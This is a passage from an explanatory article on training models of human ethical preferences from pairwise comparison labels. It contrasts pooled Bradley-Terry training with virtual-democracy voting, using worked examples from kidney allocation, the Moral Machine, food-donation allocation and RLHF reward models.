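# Learning models of human ethical preferences from individual comparison labels, compared with aggregating votes

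## What is an ethical comparison label, and how does a model learn from it?

Learning ethical preferences from comparisons is a machine learning technique for predicting which of two outcomes people will judge to be better. Researchers show people pairs of outcomes, record which one each person picks, and fit a statistical model to the answers. The model can then rank outcomes that nobody has compared. Because people disagree about ethical questions, anyone who builds such a system has to decide how to turn conflicting answers into a single choice. They can train one model on everybody's answers together. The main alternative is to keep each person's preferences separate and combine them with a voting rule, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences can be combined into a collective decision.

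Kidney allocation shows how the data arise. Two patients need a transplant and only one organ is available: which of them should get it? Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put questions of this form to more than 400 laypeople over three to five sessions, with sixty pairs in each session. They described every patient by eight features. In one of their pairs a single feature, the years of life gained, favours patient A, and the other seven favour patient B:

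| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 |
| Life-years gained from the transplant | 15 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 |
| Obesity level (0 to 4) | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of rejecting the organ (%) | 10 | 3 |

Each column is a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents one patient. The respondent's answer is one more number, such as 1 for A or 0 for B. This number is the comparison label, which records one person's judgment of which of two options is ethically better. A dataset is a list of such entries, each with two vectors and one label.

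The designers make some ethical decisions when they choose and code the features, before anyone answers a question. The obesity scale runs from 0 for underweight to 4 for morbidly obese, so a model that multiplies it by a single weight must give the step from underweight to normal the same value as the step from obese to morbidly obese. Features the designers leave out, such as the patient's age in this case, can't affect the respondent's answers or the model.

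### Utility and the chance of each answer

The standard assumption is that a person's answers reflect a utility, a number for each option such that the person prefers the option with the higher number. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that using a utility function does not presuppose utilitarianism. The numbers only represent which patient a respondent would put first, so a respondent who holds past crimes against a patient has a utility function too. Utility here also does not mean benefit to the person answering. Someone who chooses between two strangers on a waiting list gains nothing either way, and the answer records a judgement about what is right when the harm falls on others.

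The simplest utility is a weighted sum of the features. Each feature's weight is positive if having more of it favors the patient and negative if having more counts against the patient, and u(A) is the weighted sum for patient A.

If utilities alone settled every answer, a person would give the same answer to the same pair every time. People do not, because they hesitate, tire and misread. Models allow for this with a random error. Suppose that at the moment of answering, patient A's utility is u(A) + e₁ and patient B's is u(B) + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. The person picks A when

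u(A) + e₁ > u(B) + e₂, that is, when e₂ − e₁ < u(A) − u(B).

The chance of this is F(u(A) − u(B)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the errors. The two standard models differ only in the errors they assume, and therefore in F.

In the Thurstone-Mosteller model the errors follow a normal distribution. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give each error a variance of one half, so that the difference has variance one, and the chance of preferring A becomes

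P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B)),

with Φ the standard normal distribution function. In the Bradley-Terry model the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the utility gap. If utility is a weighted sum of features, the gap is the sum of each weight times the difference in that feature between the two options.

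Both curves equal one half when the utilities are equal and approach zero or one as the gap grows, so both models predict that answers are least consistent when the utilities are closest. The curves are nearly identical after rescaling. Bradley-Terry has the simpler formula, and most work on language models uses it.

### One training step by hand

Training looks for weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For a single label, the logistic loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and large when it is near 0. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for training on pairwise preferences.

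Take the pair above and keep only two features, dependents and life-years gained. Patient A is then (0, 15) and patient B is (2, 10). Assume that the model currently has a weight of 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per life-year. Then

- u(A) = 0 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1 = 1.5
- u(B) = 2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0

The gap u(A) − u(B) is −0.5. Under Bradley-Terry, the model gives A a probability of 0.38 and B a probability of 0.62. (With the same weights, Thurstone-Mosteller would give A 0.31, though fitted weights would differ to make up for the change of scale.) The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47, if the person chose B, and −ln 0.38, or about 0.97, if the person chose A.

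Say the person chose A. The training algorithm changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The change is the difference in that feature between the chosen and the rejected patient (−2 for dependents, +5 for life-years), times the probability the model gave the wrong answer (0.62), times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on dependents falls from 0.5 to about 0.488 and the weight on life-years rises from 0.1 to about 0.131. The probability of A rises to 0.42 and the loss falls to 0.87.

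The weights also set an exchange rate between dependents and life-years. Before the update, one dependent counted the same as five life-years, and after it, about 3.7. The model applies this rate to every pair of patients it ranks, including pairs that look nothing like this one. This lets it generalise from a few thousand answers to cases nobody has considered, but it also means that one person's answer about two patients affects the ranking of all the others.

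Training repeats this step many times over all the labels. When the utility is a weighted sum, the total loss has no local minima that are worse than the best one, so training reliably finds the best weights. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on the same property for the version that uses the normal distribution. If a neural network computes the utility instead, the loss function stays the same, but training is no longer guaranteed to find the best weights.

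Only differences between the resulting utilities affect the predicted probabilities, so adding 100 to every patient's utility changes none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing such a model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, by whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and by what happens when someone uses it. Noothigattu and colleagues also remark that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

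### Three places to combine the answers of ten people

If ten people instead of one compare the same pair, seven might choose B and three might choose A. The model's developers can combine these answers before, during or after training.

If the builder aggregates the votes before training, only the most common answer, the majority label, is kept. The dataset then holds one entry for this pair, B, and a split of seven to three looks the same as a split of ten to nil. If the model had only this pair to fit, training would push the utility gap up without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches one. In practice, penalties on large weights and the need to fit other pairs with the same weights limit the gap.

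During training, the builder fits a single pooled model to all ten labels. If p is the predicted probability of B, the loss on this pair is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The utility gap in favour of B settles at ln(7/3), about 0.85, if no other pair affects it. This gap reflects the size of the split but not its cause. Ten people who all favour B but each choose A by mistake three times in ten would produce the same 0.7 as seven convinced supporters of B and three of A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the usual interpretation of these models assumes the first case, treating respondents as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one shared truth.

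A builder can combine people's preferences after training. The builder first fits ten models, each to one person's labels. For a new case, each model predicts how its person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the ten predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues built a four-step system this way. Disagreements between people stay visible until the vote, but each person has to answer enough questions to train their own model.

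All three methods favour B on this pair, provided that the per-person models correctly predict the choices of the people they represent. The methods have little room to differ when there are only two options. Adding two more patients, C and D, requires some terms from voting theory.

A ranking orders the options from best to worst, and a voting rule turns many people's rankings into one winner or one ranking. Suppose the seven people rank the patients B, A, C, D, and the three rank them A, C, D, B. Seven people still prefer B to A, as in the original split.

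A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority contest. Patient B is one here, beating each rival by seven votes to three. The Copeland rule scores an option by how many of these contests it wins. The Borda rule scores an option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over people and opponents. In the familiar version with four options, each person gives three points to their top choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last.

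| Patient | Contests won (Copeland) | Points (Borda) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 23 |
| B | 3 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 13 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts the preferred option higher. All ten people rank A above C and C above D, and so do both rules. But Copeland ranks B first, while Borda ranks A first even though seven of the ten people would give the kidney to B rather than A.

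Defenders of Borda can reply that A is everyone's first or second choice, while three people put B last, and that a rule based only on who wins each contest doesn't use that information. But A's lead depends on C and D being on the list. Neither is anybody's first choice, yet if both are removed, B wins under either rule. Someone who thinks the ranking of two patients should not depend on who else is waiting will find that hard to accept.

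The dispute also applies to training, because Halpern and colleagues link pooled Bradley-Terry training to the Borda rule under idealised conditions, and majority labels to the Copeland rule. The stage at which the builder combines the answers can therefore determine which patient comes first.

### The Moral Machine

Datasets rarely have ten answers to the same question. The best-known collection of ethical comparison labels has an enormous number of different pairs and very few answers to each. It comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016 to study what people want driverless cars to do when a death is unavoidable. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

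A visitor sees a car whose brakes have failed and clicks on one of two outcomes to say what the car should do. Each outcome spares one group of one to five characters and kills another. There are 20 character types, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve focus on the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. The site also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether one of the groups is riding in it, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

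Noothigattu and colleagues represent each outcome as a vector, as was done for kidney patients. The vector has 23 numbers: one for whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, one for the legality of the crossing, a count for each of the 20 character types, and the total number of characters. They used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person. That is little data for estimating 23 weights, and they acknowledge that it may not be enough to model individual voters accurately.

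Majority labels are no better on the raw data. The site draws twelve of the thirteen dilemmas from roughly 26 million possibilities, so each dilemma gets fewer than two answers on average. That is too few for a meaningful majority, so any statement about what most people think of a particular dilemma must rely on a model that also uses answers to similar dilemmas.

The sample is limited because visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. The scenarios also present every death and every character's identity as certain, although no real car could determine these with certainty.

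### Why the method matters for language models

Comparison labels are now used mainly to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a worker reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these labels and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method. A language model takes the prompt and a response as input, its output at the last token is the score, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses. The formula is the same as in the kidney example, with a neural network in place of the two weights. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers use scores from this type of model to guide its reinforcement learning.

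The labels are coarse. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some interfaces let workers grade how strongly they prefer a response, for example on an eight-step scale, but developers still reduce the grade to a binary signal before they train the reward model. The preferred response also need not be a good one. It may be clearer, safer, more helpful or just less wrong than the other, so the label mixes ethical judgement with judgements of style and fact.

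AI systems now supply some of these labels, and according to Lambert the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. People still make some of these judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models. When those workers hold different values, their labels can conflict, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers resolve such disagreements by majority vote before training the reward model.

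## How does the voting approach turn comparisons into a decision?

Researchers often call the voting approach virtual democracy, because a model of each person votes on that person's behalf. Noothigattu and colleagues built an early version that much later work starts from, using the Moral Machine's driverless car as their test case. They intended it as a last resort, for when the car cannot technically avoid an accident and the law does not settle what it should do.

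### From comparisons to a decision in four steps

The system works as follows:

1. Data collection: each voter compares pairs of options, ideally a few dozen.
2. Learning: the system fits a model to each voter's answers.
3. Summarisation: the system combines all the individual models into one.
4. Aggregation: when a dilemma arises, the system uses the summary model to work out how voters would rank the options at hand, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

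The learning step uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model. All the system then knows about voter i is one list of weights, the weight vector βᵢ, and an option with features x has the mean utility βᵢ·x, the weighted sum before any random error. The fitted weights maximise

Σ log Φ(βᵢ·(chosen − rejected)),

where the sum runs over all the pairs that the voter compared.

The voting approach summarises the individual models as a single model because a car has a split second to react and cannot consult more than a million models. Ideally the summary model would reproduce the mix of rankings that all the individual models predict, but under normally distributed errors there is no simple formula for that mix. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore match utilities instead. If N voters each assign option x a utility with variance one half, the average of those utilities has mean β̄·x, where β̄ is the average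 of the N weight vectors. They then look for the single weight vector β whose utilities are closest to this average under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For any option x, the divergence equals a constant plus (β̄·x − β·x)², so the best choice for the summary model is β = β̄.

To make a decision, the system computes β̄·x for each available option and chooses the option with the highest value. A theorem about voting rules justifies doing this without counting votes.

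### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

The summary model gives every ranking of the options a probability. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as vote shares, so a ranking with probability 0.3 counts as though 30% of voters had submitted it. Any voting rule, such as Borda or Copeland, can then turn the shares into a decision.

The theorem rests on a relation between two options called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as many votes as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Write π(σ) for the share of votes that go to ranking σ, and σᵃᵇ for that ranking after the exchange. The condition is

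π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that places a above b.

With three options a, b and c, this means the ranking abc must be at least as common as bac, acb at least as common as bca, and cab at least as common as cba.

Real votes often fail this test. In the kidney example with four patients, seven people ranked B, A, C, D and three ranked A, C, D, B. Nobody submitted A, B, C, D, which rules out A swap-dominating B, or B, C, D, A, which rules out B swap-dominating A. Because neither patient swap-dominates the other, Copeland and Borda could disagree about who should come first.

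In the Thurstone-Mosteller model the test never fails. Suppose a has a mean utility μₐ at least as high as b's, μ_b, and take any two utility values u₁ > u₂. The model makes it more likely, or at least as likely, that a draws u₁ and b draws u₂ than the other way round. The ratio of the two probability densities is

e^(2(u₁ − u₂)(μₐ − μ_b)),

which is never below one, because neither bracket in the exponent is negative. The errors are independent, so the other options contribute the same factor on both sides. Adding up over all the utility values that produce a given ranking yields the inequality for that ranking. The same result holds for the Gumbel errors behind the Bradley-Terry model.

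The voting rule has to meet three conditions:

- It is anonymous: it ignores who cast which vote.
- It is neutral: it treats all options alike, so exchanging two options throughout the votes exchanges them in the result.
- It is monotonic: moving a winning option up in some rankings cannot make it lose, and cannot turn a losing option into a winner.

Suppose b wins and a loses under such a rule, even though a swap-dominates b. For each ranking with a above b that has more votes than the same ranking with a and b swapped, swap a and b in the surplus votes. This only moves b up and a down, so by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. But the vote shares are now the original ones with a and b swapped, so by neutrality a should win and b should lose, which is a contradiction.

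So every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule selects the option with the highest mean utility, possibly tied with others. Plurality (most first places), Borda, Copeland and many other familiar rules meet these conditions. The designer does not have to justify choosing one of them over the others, and finding the winner takes one multiplication per weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove a property they call stability. If the options shrink to a smaller set that still contains a winner, the winners in the smaller set are exactly the earlier winners that remain. This matters for a car that meets a different set of options each time. Borda is not always stable. In their example, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda elects x, but if u and v are removed, it elects y. When the votes come from a Thurstone-Mosteller or Bradley-Terry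 type model, both Borda and Copeland are stable, so A's lead over B cannot depend on C and D as it did in the kidney case.

### Where the voters and their average part ways

All of this holds for the summary model, but the original voters might not accept the same option. For example, suppose patients A and B have only two features, as before. A has no dependents and would gain 15 life-years, while B has two dependents and would gain 10. Seven people put most weight on dependents and three put most weight on life-years.

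| | Weight per dependent | Weight per life-year | Utility of B minus utility of A | Chance of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1.0 | 0.84 |
| Each of the three | 0.5 | 0.8 | −3.0 | 0.001 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.38 | −0.2 | 0.42 |

If the ten models vote, B wins by seven to three. B also wins if we account for each model's uncertainty, since the average chance of preferring B is 0.59. But the average voter prefers A, so A gets the kidney under every rule covered by the theorem.

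Averaging weight vectors adds up strengths of preference, whereas a vote counts each person equally. Even if people who feel strongly should count for more, the length of a weight vector is a poor measure of how strongly anyone feels. The model fixes the size of the random error in advance, so it can only represent a very consistent person by giving that person large weights. As a result, three people who follow a simple rule without hesitation can outweigh, in the average, seven who find the choice hard.

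On the Moral Machine data, with about 14 comparisons per voter for 23 weights, the lengths are shakier still. In most such cases some set of weights fits all of a voter's answers, and doubling those weights always fits them better. The length of the vector then depends on where the fitting algorithm stops or on a penalty that the programmer adds. (A hierarchical model, which assumes that voters' weights come from a common distribution, eases the shortage of data.)

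Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of a few models instead of one, which would better fit a population with distinct camps. Their theorem would not cover a mixture, as they note, so the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) examines how much of the result holds under two weaker relations, both of which swap-dominance implies. An option majority-dominates another if at least as many voters rank it above the other as below. It position-dominates the other if, for every position in the ranking, at least as many voters place it at that position or higher as place the other there.

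On unrestricted votes the two relations can point in opposite directions. Fioravanti and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work that comes to this with eleven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Option a beats both b and c by six votes to five, so Copeland elects a. But b has more first places than a (five against four) and more places in the top two (nine against eight), so Borda elects b. Majority dominance can also be circular, with a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of a. Several well-known rules based on majority contests, including Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Young's, sometimes elect an option over another that majority-dominates it.

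These conflicts disappear when the votes come from a model with one mean utility per option and independent errors from a common family, such as the normal, Gumbel or Poisson distribution. Both relations then put the options in the same order, so the rules that respect either relation elect the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues see this as an advantage for designers, who can defend a single decision by citing the good properties of many voting rules.

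That defence is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree only when the summary model cannot produce the kind of votes on which they would disagree. Fitting a single bell curve to each option does not change the views of the eleven voters above, or of the seven and three in the kidney example. Copeland's properties are a convincing argument for a decision only if applying Copeland to the actual votes would have produced the same decision.

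### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Each voter answered a number of random comparisons, with errors drawn from the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and the system learned weights from the answers. They then checked how often a Borda vote based on the learned weights elected the same option as one based on the true weights. In the main version, 20 voters chose among five options with ten features each. The agreement was 84.3% after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. An appendix varies the settings:

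| Voters | Options | Features | Agreement at 30 comparisons (%) | Agreement at 100 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 84.3 | 92.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 89.3 | 94.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 74.6 | 88.2 |

Adding voters improves the results because errors in individual models partly cancel, while adding features makes the results worse. The Moral Machine data have more features and fewer comparisons per voter than any row of the table, though they cover far more voters. The simulated voters also follow the assumed model exactly, so the figures don't show what happens when real people weigh features in some other way.

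The team tested the averaging step on real data. They fitted weights for all 1,303,778 Moral Machine voters from their 18,254,285 comparisons, then averaged the weights to get a summary model. Computing a full Borda count over 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they estimated it by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. The summary model chose the same option as the Borda count of these rankings in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1% with ten.

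Averaging did well on this dataset, where reversals like the one in the kidney example were evidently rare. But the Borda count and the summary both start from the same learned models, so if those models misrepresent the voters, both will be wrong and their agreement will still be high. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the learning step on these data, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test cases.

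They expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel out in the later steps. Independent mistakes may well cancel, but an error that all the models share, such as assuming that every feature has a linear effect, will not. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, similarly argues that combined preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models behind them are inaccurate.

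### A test against real group votes

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues ran something close to the missing test in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*. They asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane. Each participant ranked two, three or four passengers at a time, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person. People in groups of about 25 ranked the same three passengers as the rest of their group, and all 673 ranked the same four passengers, modelled on the Titanic, so the actual vote was known in 29 cases. The researchers held these cases back, trained a model for each person on the remaining answers, and compared the predicted winner with the actual one.

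The researchers were mainly interested in lexicographic models, which work like "women and children first". Such a model ranks the features by importance and decides by the first one on which two passengers differ. If age comes first and dependents second, a middle-aged man with three dependents ranks above a middle-aged woman with two, whatever their other features. No number of dependents can make up for a difference in age. The model is easy to explain. It also has no weights to average, and the researchers applied the voting rule directly to the predicted rankings.

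| Model for each person | Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | Plurality winner correct (%) | Borda winner correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 62 | 52 | 59 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 38 |
| Decision tree | 64 | 34 | 55 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 65 | 38 | 62 |

The lexicographic models predicted individual answers almost as well as the more complex ones. When the researchers used all the answers to find the best-fitting order for each person, it matched about 80% of them, so the drop to 62% on new pairs is largely due to a shortage of data. A neural network with two hidden layers had the same problem to a greater degree, predicting 90% of the training answers and 64% of new ones.

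The system predicted the group's winner correctly in only 10 to 18 of 29 cases, depending on the model and the rule. Random guessing among three passengers would be right about a third of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues had reported 88.8% accuracy in the simulation closest to this setting, which had 20 voters, three options and 30 comparisons per voter. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the life-jacket models had just 21 comparisons each to learn from after the test cases were removed. There are also too few cases to say which model is best. Still, the gap suggests that simulated voters are much easier to predict than real ones. All the models predicted the winner of the Titanic case, where 673 people voted, which fits the view that errors cancel in large groups, although this is only one case.

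Asking people directly for their priorities worked less well. Mohsin and colleagues had participants score the importance of each feature and turned the scores into lexicographic orders. These orders matched 65% of the participants' own choices, even when the direction of each preference (young before old, or old before young) was picked to fit those choices.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The most complete application is the system in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). It recommends which organisation, such as a food pantry, should receive each donation of surplus food collected by 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. The team, which included Noothigattu and Procaccia, two of the designers of the Moral Machine system, recruited 23 people with a stake in the outcome (employees, donors, volunteers and staff of recipient organisations), whereas the Moral Machine system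 relied on over a million anonymous visitors to a website.

Participants answered 40 to 50 comparisons in a first session, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. Each comparison showed two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, the local poverty rate, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation. The team fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers. They also tried neural networks, decision trees and non-linear utilities, but linear utilities predicted best with so little data, even though several participants clearly had non-linear preferences, favouring medium-sized organisations over small and large ones.

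Noothigattu and colleagues put the accuracy of these models at roughly 90%. Lee and colleagues report more varied accuracy on 50 new comparisons per person. Half of the 14 participants with complete data had models that were right at least 90% of the time, but individual models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% and averaged about 83%.

Participants also wrote explicit scoring rules for the same task, then chose whether those rules or the model learned from their comparisons represented them better, without knowing at first which was which. Ten of 15 chose the learned model. One recipient did not, although it had predicted 90% of his answers and his own rule had predicted 76%. He thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Predictive accuracy was the wrong test for him because an accurate model reproduced judgements that he wanted to overrule.

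For every donation, the system has each of the 23 models rank all the eligible recipients, then combines the rankings with the Borda rule, without using a summary model. This took about five seconds on average, which is fast enough for food donations but too slow for a self-driving car. A human dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and makes the choice.

Votes are weighted by the voter's role. Nearly all participants wanted this, and on average they gave 46% of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share is divided among its members. Three employees share 46 votes out of 100, while six donors share 11, so one employee counts for about eight donors. This weighting means the rule is no longer anonymous, in the sense of treating all voters alike, but the participants evidently did not think fairness required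 equal votes here.

The team ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had actually done:

| | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations across recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area (%) | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

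The system spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without longer trips. Random allocation would have spread them more evenly still, with an index of 32. The researchers compared the system with human dispatchers, whose choices they attributed partly to memory because dispatchers tended to pick recipients they had used recently. They did not compare it with a pooled model trained on all the participants' labels. Any consistent scoring formula that gave some weight to the time since the last donation could quite possibly have done as well, so the gains cannot be credited to voting itself.

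Participants generally thought the process was fair, and several said that taking part had improved their view of the organisation. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access.

Lee and colleagues also consider whether someone could answer dishonestly to steer donations. They think this is unlikely to work, because one person's answers indirectly affect many unpredictable decisions. Fioravanti and colleagues treat manipulation as an open problem. The incentive to manipulate would surely grow if voters had more to gain.

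### Developments since 2025

The planned next step for the food system was to deploy it in the field. Procaccia (2026) presented the system again in a Harvard lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, but the results were still those of the 2019 test on past donations. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023, revised March 2025) describes the systems for cars, kidney exchange and food donations as proofs of concept.

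Procaccia's lecture presents the method in three steps: data collection, learning and aggregation. It leaves out summarisation, so the choice of voting rule matters again, and Procaccia argues for Borda, which he says tolerates wrong predictions. He treats each predicted ranking as a noisy copy of the person's true ranking. Under the Mallows noise model, a prediction becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. If the Borda scores of two options are far enough apart in the true rankings, the noise is unlikely to reverse them, but close contests remain uncertain. This gives some support to the hope that errors cancel when they scatter around the truth, but not when all the models err in the same direction.

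Other researchers have reused the Moral Machine data with countries as the voters. Chandak and colleagues train one model per country, let the models vote on each new dilemma, and report that satisfaction is spread more equally than with a single global model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) has 137 countries, each represented by a learned vector of 24 weights, vote on candidate policies. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model matches less than half of the answers it was trained on. The accuracy requirement is lenient, since random guessing would match about half.

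Fourteen comparisons per person are too few to train a model for each person. Treating a country as a voter solves this problem because each model learns from thousands of answers. But a country's model pools the answers of everyone there who visited the website, so the vote only takes into account disagreements between countries, after training has combined the differing views within each country into one model.

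Language models offer another way to predict individual votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) collects paired comparisons of policy proposals to test how well these models predict individual and combined preferences. In such a system, the language model replaces the weight vector and can read a proposal as text instead of a list of features chosen in advance.

Researchers also still study averaging. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) examines how a group can settle on one fixed set of weights for ranking options when each member's own weights are known precisely. It shows that a suitable set can satisfy a form of proportionality over a long run of decisions. Learning precise weights requires many answers from each person. The paper leaves open how close a group can come to this result with fewer answers, whether by simulating a vote among noisy individual models,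 using robust methods to combine noisy weight vectors, or pooling everyone's raw answers to fit a single model.

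## How is a single model trained on everyone's labels?

A pooled model needs fewer answers from each person than the voting approach because it learns about each feature from everyone's answers. The simplest design uses one set of weights for the whole population. Other designs let the weights vary from person to person, or train a neural network to predict the answers directly.

### One score per type of patient

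Some kidney patients have a willing donor whose kidney is medically unsuitable for them. A kidney exchange lets such patient-donor pairs swap, so that each donor gives a kidney to the other's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses laypeople's moral judgements to choose between them.

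They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient characteristics a kidney policy should consider. Age was mentioned most often (80 times), followed by health behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). Dependents were mentioned 18 times. The count for age is probably inflated, because the instructions gave age as an example.

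The team then gave each of the top three characteristics two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight types of patient and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new workers judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 comparison labels.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model in its older form, where each type i has a positive score pᵢ and

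P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the logistic formula with p = e^u. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the top type can have a score of 1. In the team's example, 100 people compare each pair among three patients, a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three percentages.

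For the real data, the team estimated the scores in two ways. The direct method gives each type its own score. The attribute-based method models the logarithm of the score as a weighted sum of the three characteristics, so each disadvantage multiplies the score by a fixed factor.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Direct score | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
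| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The published table appears to put six of the attribute-based scores next to the wrong patients. The order above is the one in which the factors multiply as the model requires.)

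Cancer multiplies the score by about 0.29, frequent drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. These three factors reproduce the direct scores fairly well. The direct method was feasible only because there were few types and each appeared in thousands of answers. Eight characteristics with two values each would make 256 types and 32,640 pairs, so the builder would have to rely on weights.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that predicting new answers is easier than recovering the true weights. If answers contain no noise, the number of labels needed for prediction grows only in proportion to the number of features. But for some collections of pairs, the true weights can't be recovered even without noise. Suppose that in every training pair, the patient with more dependents would also gain more life-years. Any two positive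 weights then predict every answer, so the labels aren't enough to determine how much a dependent counts relative to a life-year. The model will do well on similar pairs, but may fail when one patient has more dependents and the other would gain more life-years.

Noise of the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone-Mosteller kind also makes prediction harder. If all the pairs are nearly tied, every answer is close to a coin flip, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed can grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. Well-spread pairs avoid this problem. When researchers can choose each question based on earlier answers, they can learn even the true weights from a reasonable number of labels. But Keswani and colleagues found in simulations that choosing questions this way did no better than asking random ones when the person's decision rule was very different from anything the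 model could represent.

### Scores are not amounts of value

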